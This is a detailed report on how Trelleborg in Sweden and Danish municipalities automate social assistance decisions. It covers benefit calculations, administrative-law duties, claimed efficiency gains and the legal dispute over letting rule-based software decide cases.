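# Automated social assistance decisions in Sweden and Denmark, and what they show about delegating judgment to AI

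## Social assistance and the law that governs decisions about it

Social assistance is means-tested money that a municipality pays to people who cannot support themselves from wages, savings or other benefits. In Sweden it is called *ekonomiskt bistånd*, and the part that covers everyday living is *försörjningsstöd*. The Danish counterpart is *kontanthjælp*, or cash benefit. Both countries have automated part of the work. Since about 2017, Trelleborg, a town of roughly 40,000 people in the far south of Sweden, has let a program decide some applications without a caseworker looking at them. Since 2020, all Danish municipalities have moved their cash benefits to a shared, partly automatic system, Kommunernes Ydelsessystem (KY). The municipalities' joint IT body, KOMBIT, procured it, and the company Netcompany built it.

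Trelleborg's program and KY both follow fixed rules that people wrote in advance. Neither learns from past cases, and neither is a language model. They are worth studying because they are used in decisions that people depend on for rent and food, and for which administrative law sets duties that apply whether a person or a program decides.

### Who receives the money, and how much

Sweden's Social Services Act (Svensk författningssamling, 2025) gives a right to assistance to anyone who cannot meet their own financial needs or have them met in another way. The assistance must secure a "reasonable standard of living". In its guidelines, Söderköpings kommun, a municipality in the south-east, follows case law in interpreting this as what a low earner in the area can afford. Applicants who can work must be available for work unless they have an acceptable reason not to be. Typical applicants are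 unemployed people with little or no unemployment insurance, people too ill to work who receive little or no sickness benefit, and recent immigrants. The municipality's social welfare board, a committee of politicians, has the legal authority to decide cases but delegates most of them to its staff.

To calculate the amount of assistance, the municipality starts with a national norm (*riksnorm*), which the government sets for food, clothing, leisure, hygiene, telephone and similar costs. It adds reasonable actual costs for housing, household electricity, travel to work, home insurance, and union and unemployment fund fees, then subtracts the household's income. Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i socialtjänstförordningen (2025:468)* (2025) sets the norm for 2026. Here is the calculation for a single mother with an eight-year-old child, using invented housing costs and income.

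| Item | Kronor a month |
|---|---|
| Personal costs, single adult | 3,940 |
| Personal costs, child aged 7–10 | 3,820 |
| Shared household costs, two people | 1,410 |
| **National norm** | **9,170** |
| Rent, electricity and home insurance | 8,000 |
| **Recognised need** | **17,170** |
| Income from other benefits | −10,000 |
| **Social assistance** | **7,170** |

Suppose she has received support for six months in a row and then takes a job that pays 4,000 kronor after tax. Under the Act, the municipality disregards a quarter of her earnings from employment for the next two years, so it counts 3,000 kronor. Her assistance falls to 4,170 kronor, and she is 1,000 kronor better off for working.

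A spreadsheet can do all of this, but the inputs are harder to determine. The board must decide whether the rent is reasonable for a household of this size in this town, whether the applicant has looked for work, and, if not, whether she has an acceptable reason. If there are "special reasons" in an individual case, the board must also count costs above the norm, and it may count them below the norm. These decisions involve discretion, which is the room that the law leaves, or requires, for judging a case that no fixed rule settles.

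Swedish recipients normally apply again every month, although the Act's chapter on financial needs, as parliament adopted it in 2025, does not set a period. They reapply because wages, bills and the number of people at home change, and the right covers only needs that the person cannot otherwise meet. A one-month grant also lapses by itself, so the municipality does not have to revoke it when the recipient's situation improves. Monthly renewal produces a steady stream of near-identical applications, which Trelleborg assigned to its software.

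From 1 January 2027, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i socialtjänstlagen (2025:400)* (2026) limits support for households with more than three children. It also makes it harder to grant support above the norm. Special reasons will still be enough for children and for pupils under 21, but everyone else will need "exceptional reasons". A companion ordinance, Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i socialtjänstförordningen (2025:468)* (2026), replaces the method for calculating the norm. The new method starts from reference values at June 2024 prices, adjusts them by a price index and adds two per cent. For the mother and child above, the reference values come to 8,102 kronor. The new method would yield the 2026 amount of 9,170 kronor only if prices had risen by about 11 per cent in two years. Any software that calculates the benefit has to incorporate these changes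 by New Year, while still applying the old rules to applications that arrived earlier and concern earlier months.

Denmark bases the benefit on a person's category rather than on an itemised budget. Since 1 July 2025 there have been three main rates, according to a note from the City of Copenhagen (Københavns Kommune, 2026). The minimum rate goes to people who do not meet the residence and employment requirements, for example immigrants. The basic rate is for those under 30. The higher rate goes to people over 30, and to those aged 25 or over who meet a special employment requirement. The employment ministry's December 2025 guidance, which was amended a month later, listed the rates as 7,095, 7,529 and 13,060 kroner a month (Beskæftigelsesministeriet, *Vejledning om satser m.v. 2026*, 2025). There are also supplements for children, single parents and some young people. Income above a set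 allowance reduces the benefit, and recipients who fail to meet certain duties lose a fixed sum per day or per incident.

This kind of scheme relies less on working out each person's costs than the Swedish one does, but the benefit depends heavily on putting the person in the right category. If a municipality wrongly places someone on the minimum rate instead of the higher one, that person loses 5,965 kroner a month. Classification also mattered under the 225-hour rule, which cut cash benefits for long-term recipients who had not done 225 hours of ordinary work in the past 12 months, unless they were exempt. The reform that introduced the three rates abolished this rule, as the Danish labour market agency STAR (2024) informed the municipalities.

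### What an authority owes the person

In both countries these duties apply to *decisions*, so it matters what counts as one. Ankestyrelsen, the Danish national appeals board, tells caseworkers in a writing guide that they make a decision when they determine what is to apply to the citizen. According to the Danish Ombudsman's review of eight Copenhagen cases, *Partshøring og meddelelse af afgørelser i 8 sager om kontanthjælp* (2009), granting, stopping and reducing cash benefits are all decisions. If a program applies a reduction that lowers one month's payment, that is therefore a decision in law, even if nobody thought of it as one.

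The authority must first investigate. *The Administrative Procedure Act (2017:900)*, the Government Offices of Sweden's English text of the statute that governs Swedish authorities, obliges it to do so as far as the nature of the matter requires and, where necessary, to ask questions so that the applicant can clarify or complete the request. Danish law likewise makes the authority responsible for having reliable information on the relevant facts before it decides.

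The authority must then hear the person. A Swedish authority has to show the party all material of importance for the decision and allow time for comment, unless this is obviously unnecessary. In social services cases, the person may usually also speak to the board directly. The Danish duty (*partshøring*) covers facts that count against the person, that matter substantially to the outcome, and that the person cannot be presumed to know the authority holds. The authority invites comment in a hearing letter, or by telephone if the caseworker makes a note of the call. The Danish Ombudsman has explained that a person who already knows a fact must still be heard if they do not know that the authority will use it in their case. A municipality need not always ask about age, civil status or a final tax assessment, because the person seldom has anything to correct in such register data. The Ombudsman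 has called this exception a limited one, and its exact scope matters a good deal for software that runs on register data.

Swedish authorities must give reasons for a decision that affects someone more than trivially, including the provisions they applied and the circumstances that decided the matter. Danish authorities must give reasons for a written decision unless it grants everything the person asked for. Both countries require the authority to tell the person the outcome and explain how to appeal. In Denmark, a decision generally has no legal effect until it reaches the person concerned.

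Human caseworkers have broken these rules as well, so a comparison with software should not assume that their decisions were correct. The Copenhagen cases dated from before 2007, and in all but one the municipality had acted on its own initiative, mostly to stop or cut someone's benefit. The Ombudsman found errors in how the municipality had heard the person concerned in seven of the eight cases, and in three it had never told the person of its decision. He conceded that eight randomly chosen cases were a limited basis for judging a municipality, but thought the tendency unmistakable. He accepted Copenhagen's explanation that it had been reorganising, but held that people were still entitled to correct handling.

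### Appeals and ombudsmen

Applicants in Sweden have three weeks from learning of a decision to appeal it. They send the appeal to the municipality. Before forwarding it to the administrative court (*förvaltningsrätten*), the municipality must correct a decision that is obviously wrong in some significant respect, if it can do so quickly and without harm to any private party. The court can change the outcome. A further appeal, to the administrative court of appeal, requires leave. Decisions on social assistance take effect at once, so appealing a refusal does not by itself lead to payment.

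Under Denmark's Legal Security Act, appeals go to Ankestyrelsen and must be made within four weeks. The municipality must first reassess its decision, and Ankestyrelsen gives it four weeks to do so, or less if the matter is urgent. If the municipality stands by its decision, it sends the appeal to Ankestyrelsen with its reasons.

The ombudsmen are outside this chain. Sweden's parliament appoints four Parliamentary Ombudsmen, known together as JO, to review whether authorities follow the law. They act on complaints or on their own initiative, and JO reports that about one complaint in ten ends in some form of criticism. The criticism is not binding, though authorities almost always comply. JO can also act as a special prosecutor, with discretion over whether to open a criminal investigation or bring charges (Parliamentary Ombudsmen, 2024). JO cannot overturn a decision or award anyone a benefit.

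The Danish Ombudsman is in much the same position. The Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman's *About the Ombudsman* says that the Ombudsman can criticise an authority and recommend that it reopen a case, but cannot make decisions himself. Under *The Ombudsman Act*, also published by the Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman, a complainant whose case can be appealed must wait for the appeals board to rule before going to the Ombudsman. An ombudsman in either country can therefore find that a series of decisions broke the law, but each decision stands until the municipality, the appeals board or a court changes it.

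### Kinds of software

An online application form only takes in the application. Decision support software gathers data and calculates or proposes an outcome, which a human then approves or changes. An automated decision takes effect without any human having considered the case. Many systems combine decision support with automated decisions, and the hand-off is the point where the software passes a case to a caseworker or a caseworker passes it to the software. Few Swedish municipalities had automated any of this work by 2019. *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare*, a report by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, cites a survey by the municipalities' association in which 36 per cent of municipalities took applications online and 8 per cent used some form of automation. Only Trelleborg used automation to make decisions.

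Decision software also differs in how it reaches a result. A fixed-rule program follows instructions that someone wrote, such as "if the child is between seven and ten, add 3,820 kronor." The same inputs always give the same result, and a wrong rule gives the same wrong result in every case it covers. Trelleborg uses robotic process automation (RPA), in which a program follows such rules to operate other programs as a clerk would, opening files, copying and comparing information, and filling in forms. A machine-learning system instead derives a pattern from many past cases, and nobody writes down the threshold for approval. A language model, trained on vast amounts of text, can read a letter explaining why the rent went up and draft a reasoned answer, but its answer may change if the same facts are worded differently.

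The software was only one part of what Trelleborg changed. In *Trelleborgsmodellen* (2019), a master's thesis on how the arrangement came about, Höglund Rydén found that it also included a strong focus on getting people into work, a digital application process and other online services.

### Timeline

- **2015:** Trelleborg introduces its online application.
- **2017:** The town begins to let software decide some applications, the first Swedish municipality to do so in social services.
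- **June 2018:** Simon Vinge, chief economist at the social workers' union Akademikerförbundet SSR, asks Trelleborg how its program reaches decisions.
- **1 July 2018:** Sweden's new Administrative Procedure Act takes effect. It provides that a decision can "be made automatically".
- **September 2019:** Vinge complains to JO about the answers he has received.
- **January 2020:** The Swedish government orders an inquiry into automated decisions in municipalities and regions.
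- **2020:** KY becomes the shared benefits system of the Danish municipalities.
- **1 July 2022:** An amendment to Sweden's Local Government Act gives municipal boards an express power to decide by automated means.
- **1 July 2025:** Sweden's new Social Services Act comes into force. On the same day Denmark's three-rate system replaces the old benefits, and the 225-hour rule ends.
- **June 2026:** Sweden publishes the new norm method and the limit for large families, both to apply from 1 January 2027.

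## How Trelleborg's software decides a monthly application

Trelleborg's labour market department handles social assistance, which is the social services office's job in most Swedish municipalities, and it also ran the software. The fullest account of how the software worked is Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen's *Digital Discretion* (2022). They interviewed two politicians, three managers and two caseworkers between 2017 and 2019, read the department's internal reports and tried out the online application. They did not interview applicants, so the account reflects how staff and politicians understood the process.

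### The first application

A new applicant logged in to the municipality's website with an electronic ID and listed the household's members, income, and expenses such as rent, broadband, medicine, childcare and home insurance. The site explained the rules in Swedish, English and Arabic, but applicants had to fill in the form in Swedish. Those who struggled could get help at a desk in the city hall or apply on paper. In 2017, three-quarters of applications came in online.

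The website then offered times for a meeting the next day with a caseworker who specialised in the labour market. This caseworker checked that the applicant had registered as unemployed, had applied for jobs and had a CV, but tried to keep these checks short and spend the time on an activity plan for finding work. The plan went into the computer system with follow-up dates. Applicants who could not work had to supply a certificate, and a different caseworker helped them.

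Department staff checked every tenth application, and only those applicants had to send in proof of their income and expenses. They might also wait longer for a decision. In May 2019 the department began to require documents, such as a rental contract or a rent invoice, with new applications.

### The monthly renewal

A recipient who reapplied online got a decision from the software unless something made it stop. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen describe parts of the process, AlgorithmWatch describes others, and UiPath's *RPA in the Public Sector*, a customer story from the company whose product the town used, adds some practical detail. Together they give roughly this sequence:

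1. The recipient fills in the month's income and expenses online.
2. Early in the morning, before staff arrive, the program collects all the online applications from the past 24 hours.
3. The program logs in to the case management system, ProCapita, as a caseworker would. It copies in the details from the form and puts them in a spreadsheet for checking.
4. It compares the details with the previous month's, and fetches tax, income and student loan data from a database that draws on seven agencies.
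5. It checks that the recipient is active as a job seeker and has a current activity plan, and it calculates the benefit.
6. If the recipient's situation has changed significantly, the program stops and forwards the application to a caseworker. Otherwise it issues a decision and, if the decision is favourable, a payment. The recipient gets a text message and an email, and can read the decision online.

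By the time staff came in, the program had already made its decisions, and a report listed who had received a payment and who had not. Staff could then overrule the program.

To write the rules, the department filmed a caseworker at work, and programmers turned the film into instructions. According to UiPath, staff mainly demonstrated how they reached decisions that led to a payment. Refusals were harder to automate because they can have many different grounds and the municipality has to state the right one, whereas approving rent and electricity needs little explanation. Many applications are also partly approved and partly refused, and in September 2017 a manager said that the program could not yet handle these.

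This changed in July 2018, when staff wrote template texts for various kinds of refusal, according to Ranerup and Henriksen's *Robot takeover* (2019), a conference draft of the same study that they marked as work in progress. A caseworker told them that autumn that the program could now make negative decisions, for example when an activity plan was missing. Caseworkers still had to look more closely at some refusals. In 2017, another caseworker had explained that the decision was negative if the system held no plan or no dates for following it up. Caseworkers drew up and entered the plans, so a rule of this kind could not distinguish a recipient who had refused to cooperate from one whose caseworker had forgotten to enter a date.

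### Two households

In an example with two invented households, the single mother with an eight-year-old child whose assistance came to 7,170 kronor a month under the 2026 norm reapplies with the same rent and the same income from other benefits as last month. A father who also has an eight-year-old had identical finances to hers last month, but he has since moved to a more expensive flat to be near a school that can give his daughter the support she needs.

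| Kronor a month | Mother this month, father last month | Father this month |
|---|---|---|
| National norm | 9,170 | 9,170 |
| Rent, electricity and home insurance | 8,000 | 10,500 |
| Income from other benefits | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| **Social assistance** | **7,170** | **9,670, or less** |

The program finds that the mother's form matches last month's form and the agencies' data, and that her activity plan is current. It calculates 7,170 kronor, issues the decision and starts the payment. No caseworker looks at her application unless staff pick it out for a check.

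The program stops processing the father's application because his housing costs have risen by 2,500 kronor. It could calculate a benefit of 9,670 kronor, but the municipality owes him that amount only if the new rent is reasonable. A caseworker has to consider the size of the household, local rents, the daughter's needs and whether he could have found a cheaper home near the school. If the caseworker accepts only 8,800 kronor of the housing cost, the benefit is 7,970 kronor and he has to cover the other 1,700 himself.

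Some changes are harder to detect. Suppose the mother's child has developed coeliac disease and now needs more expensive food. If she does not know that she can ask for money above the norm, her form looks the same as last month's and the program renews the old amount. A busy caseworker might have missed the change too, but could have asked about it. AlgorithmWatch gives no threshold for a "significant" change, so it is unclear how much rent or income could change before a human looked at the application.

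### How many applications the software decided

In October 2018 Trelleborg's Department of Labour presented monthly figures for January to August, apparently of that year. According to its *Handling welfare support with RPA*, the software did the calculation in 63 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the month, but made the decision and the payment in only 26 to 37 per cent. The simple averages are 72 and 33 per cent, so in about four cases out of ten the software seems to have worked only as decision support.

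Other figures are close to these, but they do not all measure the same thing. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2020 that the software handled around one in three *reapplications*. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, citing municipal reports, state that it handled 30 per cent of *online* applications entirely. Since a quarter of applicants did not apply online, that would be 22 or 23 per cent of all applications. They also state that the software handled 85 per cent of online applications at least in part. This is higher than any month in the department's slides, and the 2019 draft describes 85 per cent as a goal the municipality set in autumn 2017. The draft gives the actual results for August 2017 as about 70 per cent calculated and 41 per cent decided. If the slides do refer to 2018, the figures for the following August were 71 and 36 per cent, so the software's share of decisions was not growing.

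All of these figures come directly or indirectly from the municipality, and none is a count of decisions. UiPath reports more than 300 applications a month, which seems about right because it would make the average payment in 2017 roughly 9,700 kronor. If the program decided a third of them, it made about 100 decisions a month. If the 30 per cent applies only to online applications, the number is nearer 70. Either way, the program, which became nationally known, was deciding a few applications each working day.

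UiPath also says the town decided to adopt its digital agenda in August 2018. Automated decisions must have begun earlier, since Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen date them to early spring 2017 and the draft already has results for that August.

### The municipality's defence

Eleonore Schlyter, the unit's manager, told AlgorithmWatch that the municipality always makes an individual assessment, because every recipient meets a caseworker when they first apply and a human checks any new circumstances. Another manager thought the meeting between caseworker and applicant should count as an important part of the decision. A caseworker quoted in the 2019 draft said, "It is always a caseworker that stands behind a decision."

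Recipients in Trelleborg may well have had more contact with staff than recipients elsewhere. They had to attend open houses, where caseworkers helped them prepare for interviews and contact employers, and those who needed support for longer had follow-up meetings. One manager said that recipients met a labour market caseworker several times a week, whereas under the old routine they had seen a social worker once a month to discuss their application.

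But the caseworkers who met recipients did not decide about money. The staff who handled the benefit dealt with applicants by post, by telephone or through the website. What the labour market caseworker learned in a meeting seems to have reached the program mainly through the activity plan, which was either current or not. A caseworker might know that a recipient's marriage was breaking up, or that a child was not sleeping, without this affecting the next morning's calculation.

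The first assessment also gets older. Someone who receives assistance for two years applies 24 times, and each renewal is a new decision about a new month. When the software grants the twentieth application, no human has considered it, although someone has considered the person at some point. The decision is therefore automated in the sense defined earlier. Whether Swedish law allowed a municipality to make decisions this way was disputed.

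The defence therefore depends heavily on the hand-off. If the program reliably stops whenever something relevant has changed, an old assessment may be good enough for a household like the mother's. To test this, caseworkers would need to assess a sample of automated renewals afresh and count how often they reached a different result. The department checked every tenth application, but only to see whether the applicant's figures were true. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen say that they did not investigate whether decisions by the software or by caseworkers were fair and uniform. In a 2017 report that they quote, the municipality said that the decisions "are correct because they are based on the rules".

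### Faster decisions

The municipality and its partners have claimed that automation made decisions faster, freed up staff and reduced payments. The claim about speed has the most figures to support it, but they differ. The OECD's *New ways of providing social support through process automation*, an entry in a database of public-sector innovations, gives the old processing time as ten days.

| Source | Before | After |
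|---|---|---|
| OECD | 10 days | 1 day |
| UiPath | 8 days on average, up to 20 for new applications | Within 24 hours |
| Ranerup and Henriksen | About 8 days | 1 day, by December 2014 |
| AlgorithmWatch | Up to 2 days | Less than a minute |

By December 2014 (third row), the department was making decisions in one day, according to a municipal report. That was before the online application arrived in 2015 and more than two years before the software began making decisions. In 2016, also before the software, everyone who applied online got a decision within one working day, according to the OECD entry. The wait therefore fell from eight or ten days to one because people reorganised their own work, though UiPath presents the eight-day wait as the problem that its product helped to solve.

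AlgorithmWatch's figure of two days probably describes the department after that reorganisation. The program takes "less than a minute" to process an application, but it ran only once a day, so someone who applied at nine in the morning would still get the decision the next day. For the applicant, the software at most shortened a wait of a day or two to one day. That still helps a person who is short of food, but it is a much smaller improvement than the published comparisons suggest.

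### Fewer caseworkers

UiPath reports that the software freed two employees from repetitive tasks, and that the department moved them to work that required human decisions. Schlyter told the company that the aim was never to reduce staff involvement. Neither statement is evidence that the department cut the number of caseworkers.

Even that is hard to explain by the software alone. Schlyter said that before automation, staff took three to five minutes to approve an application and up to 17 minutes to refuse one. If the software took over 100 approvals a month, it saved between five and eight hours of work. If it had taken over all 300 applications, and every one had been a 17-minute refusal, it would have saved 85 hours, or about half of one full-time job. Either the timings leave out much of the work, or most of the time saved came from other changes. Staff may have saved time because the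 department had stopped asking most applicants for supporting documents, which left less paper to read. Faster decisions may also have helped, because people who get an answer the next day have less reason to call and ask about their application, as applicants regularly did when decisions took eight days.

### Lower payments

According to the department's slides, social assistance payments fell by 11 per cent between 2016 and 2017, from 39.2 to 34.9 million kronor, and the number of people who left assistance for work or studies rose from 369 to 450.

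These figures cover benefits paid, not administrative costs, and a program that applies the same rules as a caseworker to the same applications pays out the same amounts. Payments can fall only if fewer people apply or qualify, if the municipality refuses more applicants, or if checks against other agencies' data reveal unreported income. More refusals by the software are an unlikely explanation for 2017, because the department was still working out how to automate refusals that year. The slides do not separate the effects of the other possibilities.

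The extra departures could account for the whole fall, without any separate saving from automation. Divided among the 81 additional people who left, the 4.4 million kronor comes to 54,000 kronor each, or between five and six months of assistance at the average payment estimated above. People who leave at a steady rate over a year miss an average of about six months of payments in that year. This calculation is rough and assumes that the 81 would otherwise have stayed on assistance.

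More people may have left because Trelleborg had reorganised its whole approach around getting people into work, with next-day meetings, compulsory activity plans and open houses. According to the OECD entry, "Technology was not the focus of change". The reorganisation could be responsible even though it began before 2016 and the software arrived in 2017, because job support can take more than a year to show its full effect, and two annual totals are too few to show whether payments were already falling. A comparison with other towns would help to show how much was due to the job market, but the slides don't include one.

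The software may have helped indirectly, by giving staff more time for job seekers. Schlyter attributed the lower payments to both the software and the relocation of staff. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen also raise the possibility that costs fell because more people supported themselves, but they did not try to measure this. The published figures imply that the software freed little working time, so its share was probably small.

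### Whether the software is still in use

It is unclear whether Trelleborg's software still decides applications in 2026 and, if so, how many and in what form. AlgorithmWatch described it as operating in 2020. Later municipal documents show that the labour market department still handles social assistance and has taken on more of it, but they do not mention the software.

If Trelleborg's software is still running, it may now be deciding applications from neighbouring Svedala as well. Svedala kommun's *Socialnämndens protokoll* (2021) records that in June 2021 Svedala was about to begin closer cooperation with Trelleborg's department on social assistance and job support. Svedala kommun's *Socialnämnden protokoll* (2025) shows Trelleborg's labour market board presenting its 2024 results for Svedala in both areas, and Svedala kommun's *Socialnämnden protokoll* (2026) lists the board's annual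 report for 2025 among the papers received. The 2025 and 2026 minutes don't quote the annual reports, which are the most likely place to find a count of automated decisions.

In June 2025, Trelleborgs kommun (2025) responded to the government inquiry that had proposed a new norm and limits on support above it. The department could have mentioned automated decisions there, but the response covers only other matters, such as medical certificates, activity plans and data from the employment agency. The municipality welcomes a modernised norm because fewer individual assessments could mean less administration for each application. It also asks the government to define exactly what the norm covers, so that staff do not have to assess every purchase of painkillers and plasters.

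## Who may let software make the decision

When Trelleborg's program began granting renewals in 2017, it was doubtful whether a Swedish municipality had the power to delegate decisions to software. The doubt goes back to how municipalities were first run. In the many small municipalities of the nineteenth century, elected laymen made every decision together, and rural municipalities often had no employees. SOU (2021), the report of a government inquiry into municipal decision-making, explains that the law is still based on that arrangement, although staff now make a large share of the decisions.

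### The argument against Trelleborg

The objection runs as follows:

1. The power to decide belongs to the elected council and its boards. Employees have none of their own, apart from a few posts that other statutes name, such as head teachers.
2. A board may delegate its power, but only to those whom the Local Government Act lists. Before July 2022 these were the board's presiding members, a committee, a single member or substitute, and an employee.
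3. A computer program is none of these.
4. Deciding on social assistance requires delegated power.

So a municipality could not let a program decide on social assistance. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2020 that everyone except Trelleborg and its lawyers took this view. The report did not give the lawyers' reasoning, but a defender of the town could have disputed either of the last two steps of the argument.

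One objection to the third is that the program is only a tool, like a calculator, used by the caseworker who holds the delegated power. This would fit the claim by Trelleborg's staff that a caseworker always stands behind a decision. But the preparatory works to the Administrative Procedure Act define an automated decision as one that a machine makes without any official taking an active part in deciding the individual case. Trelleborg's program issued its decisions before staff arrived in the morning, so no official took part in making them, even if one could overrule them later.

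As an exception to the fourth step, employees need no delegated power for purely executive measures, such as charging a fee under a fixed tariff or allocating a nursery place by a clear queuing rule. The exception covers only measures that leave no room for independent judgment, and SOU notes that the courts have read it narrowly. When the mother's rent and income are the same as last month, the arithmetic requires no judgment, so her renewal looks rather like an executive measure. But deciding whether she has special reasons for support above the norm does require judgment, even in a month when nobody raises the matter.

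### Why the 2018 rule did not settle it

Section 28 of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows decisions to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. The Act applies to municipal as well as state authorities, but under section 4, a different rule in another law or ordinance takes precedence. The Local Government Act has its own rules on who decides, and they apply to every kind of municipal matter. Section 28 therefore did not change the list of permitted delegates or give Trelleborg the authority it needed.

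State agencies have no such list, and for them the rule largely confirmed existing practice. The Social Insurance Agency had automated part of its work on temporary parental benefit in 2006, and by 2017 its system was deciding about 61 per cent of some 4.4 million applications a year. If the system cannot grant an application, a caseworker decides it, so the software never refuses anyone, whereas Trelleborg's program could refuse some applications.

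In May 2019 Sveriges Kommuner och Regioner (SKR), the association of Sweden's municipalities and regions, asked the government to put a rule like section 28 into the Local Government Act. SKR complained that the existing provisions kept its members from making full use of the technology. So even the main promoter of municipal automation did not rely on Trelleborg's reading of the law.

### Proposals instead of decisions

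Other towns copied the software, but because of the legal dispute, almost all of them used it only as decision support. *Robothandläggare i socialtjänsten* (Arnelid, 2021) reports that 17 municipalities had automated their processing of social assistance by the end of 2019, and that more than a hundred planned to begin in the next few years. In these towns, a social worker had to review the program's proposal and make the decision, a step Arnelid attributes to the Local Government Act.

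Arnelid, who spent three months at SKR's office in 2019 and 2020, describes how it actively promoted the idea. In one heading, she sums up Trelleborg's standing there as "from rebel to model". SKR ran workshops, helped build the service caseworkers use to fetch data from state agencies, and hired the consultancy PwC to lead a project for towns about to start. Twelve municipalities took part in the project's second round.

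Kungsbacka, a town on the west coast, introduced the Trelleborg model in 2018, and 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest. Most of them did not come back. Inger Grahn, a local union representative, told AlgorithmWatch that they were protesting both the doubtful legality of automated decisions and the accompanying reorganisation. As in Trelleborg, the labour department was to take over social assistance, and caseworkers feared that a department focused on getting people into jobs would overlook other matters, such as how the children were doing. One social worker told Swedish Radio that she found it hard to believe a robot could make individual assessments.

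The resignations are therefore poor evidence of what social workers thought of the software alone. By early 2020 Kungsbacka had not let a program decide anything, so the staff had left over a reorganisation and a kind of automation that was not yet in use.

### The 2022 amendment

The government formally ordered the inquiry on 6 February 2020, slightly later than the January date AlgorithmWatch gave. The inquiry reported in March 2021 and found no real reason to allow automated decisions in state agencies but not in municipalities. It called the state's experience largely good, which seems generous given the National Audit Office audit that its report summarises. The office had found that automation made agencies more efficient but that they did too little to check whether the automated decisions were correct.

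The government's bill, *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner* (Regeringen, 2022), followed in February. In a report with the same title, the parliamentary committee on the constitution (Konstitutionsutskottet) recommended that parliament adopt the bill, and the change took effect on 1 July 2022. Chapter 6, section 37 of the Local Government Act now lets a board delegate its power to "an automated decision function", either in a particular matter or in a group of matters.

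Section 38 sets the limits. The older bans on delegation still apply, so a board must itself decide matters such as the goals of its work and cases of major importance to an individual. Four further bans apply only to software:

| What a board may not delegate to software | The government's reason |
|---|---|
| Matters open only to legality review, where any member of the municipality may complain but the court can only annul the decision | Several safeguards in the Administrative Procedure Act do not apply |
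| Decisions that nobody may appeal, such as some on residents' parking | EU law may require a right of appeal |
| Procurement | The Administrative Procedure Act does not fully apply |
| Systems in which users choose among approved providers | Mostly the same, with one exception for the sake of a uniform rule |

The board remains responsible for what the software decides. Before delegating, it must make sure that automated decisions in that category of cases would be lawful, and afterwards it must follow up and check the system. It must also keep staff with the authority to handle cases the software cannot process and to correct mistakes. The government added that automation does not justify imposing requirements that have no basis in law. It cited a January 2020 decision by the Health and Social Care Inspectorate but did not name the municipality involved.

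### Whether the amendment covers social assistance

None of the four bans applies to social assistance, because an applicant can appeal and the court can replace the decision with its own. But the preparatory works don't state that software may decide these cases.

In its 2019 request, SKR named social assistance among the matters suitable for automation, but the inquiry quoted only two of SKR's other examples, nursery places and permits for special transport. Lennerbrant (2021) pointed this out on behalf of JO in *Yttrande över betänkandet En väl fungerande ordning för val och beslutsfattande*. He supported the reform but found the guidance sparse and thought a fuller discussion of SKR's examples would have been valuable. The union Akademikerförbundet SSR, which opposed the proposal, wanted the law to list cases in which someone must be able to explain the decision. The government preferred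 to leave the exact boundary to those who apply the law.

According to the bill, automation may suit decisions where clear rules determine when to grant an application and where the facts come only from the applicant, or from elsewhere with the applicant's approval. Typical conditions in such rules are place of residence or a certain distance. The authority must also be able to investigate sufficiently and give reasons that fit the individual. Some decisions within one type of matter may qualify while others do not, because they depend on a different part of the same provision.

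Under this guidance, the mother's unchanged renewal has a fair chance of qualifying for an automated decision if she has approved the use of data from other agencies. The father's renewal does not, because someone has to judge whether his new rent is reasonable.

The mother has an eight-year-old, and the Social Services Act in force at the time required that children be able to express their views in matters that concern them. The SOU inquiry thought it would be hard to take a child's views into account unless a human made the decision, but it did not apply this to social assistance. The mother's benefit pays for her child's food and clothes, so the duty may cover its renewal. If it does, the amendment does not allow a program to make the decision. The bill repeats the inquiry's general point about social services but does not settle whether the duty applies here.

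Municipalities have been cautious so far. Sundsvall, in northern Sweden, started with school travel, where the software checks the distance between home and school, according to Sundsvalls kommun's *Automatiserade beslut för elevresor* (2022). A benefit that depends on that distance hardly tests the new power. The municipality's *Checklista för bedömning av automatiserat beslutsfattande* gives such a benefit as an example of a purely executive decision, which can be made without delegation from a board. It also warns staff about the special requirements in social services.

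*Från blankett till robot?*, by Lindgren, Toll and colleagues, covers four municipalities studied between 2020 and 2023. One had more than 20 software robots, two had a few and one had none. The study also reports that several Swedish municipalities have automated social assistance "partly", which suggests that the proposal-and-approval arrangement outlasted the law that produced it.

### No ruling on Trelleborg's own decisions

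No court or ombudsman appears to have ruled on whether Trelleborg had the power to let its program decide. Simon Vinge's complaint to JO was about how the town had answered his questions, and it was still pending when AlgorithmWatch reported on it. A journalist's court case was about access to the code. Lennerbrant's response for JO, written four years after the program started, cites no decision on the matter, and neither does the government's discussion of automated decisions in its bill.

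The courts could easily never have considered whether software may make these decisions. Applicants the program approved had no reason to appeal, and those it refused would have wanted money. A court could award that by recalculating the benefit, regardless of whether a person or a program had made the first decision.

The need for an amendment is good evidence that the earlier practice lacked support in law, because the inquiry and the government both assumed that municipalities could automate every step except the decision itself. Their assumption is not a judgment on Trelleborg, however. The amendment did not approve earlier decisions retroactively.

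### Article 22 and the Danish dispute

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health or their performance at work. EU data protection authorities give the refusal of a statutory social benefit as an example of a legal effect, so a decision on social assistance has one. There are exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

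It is less clear whether Article 22 covers a program that only adds and subtracts. The Swedish government saw signs that the article was meant only for profiling, but did not rely on them. It argued that the Administrative Procedure Act provides suitable safeguards anyway, including access to the file, the right to comment, correction and appeal. That argument also explains the bans in section 38, most of which concern matters where these safeguards are missing or incomplete.

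Others doubted that the safeguards were enough. In *En väl fungerande ordning för val och beslutsfattande i kommuner och regioner*, the Lund law faculty's response to the inquiry, Persson, Wenander and Carlin cited criticism by the legal scholar Markku Suksi and suggested considering further rules, particularly on transparency. The organisation Centrum för rättvisa wanted the law to guarantee that people learn when a decision is automated and can have it reconsidered on request. The government considered the existing rules on correction sufficient.

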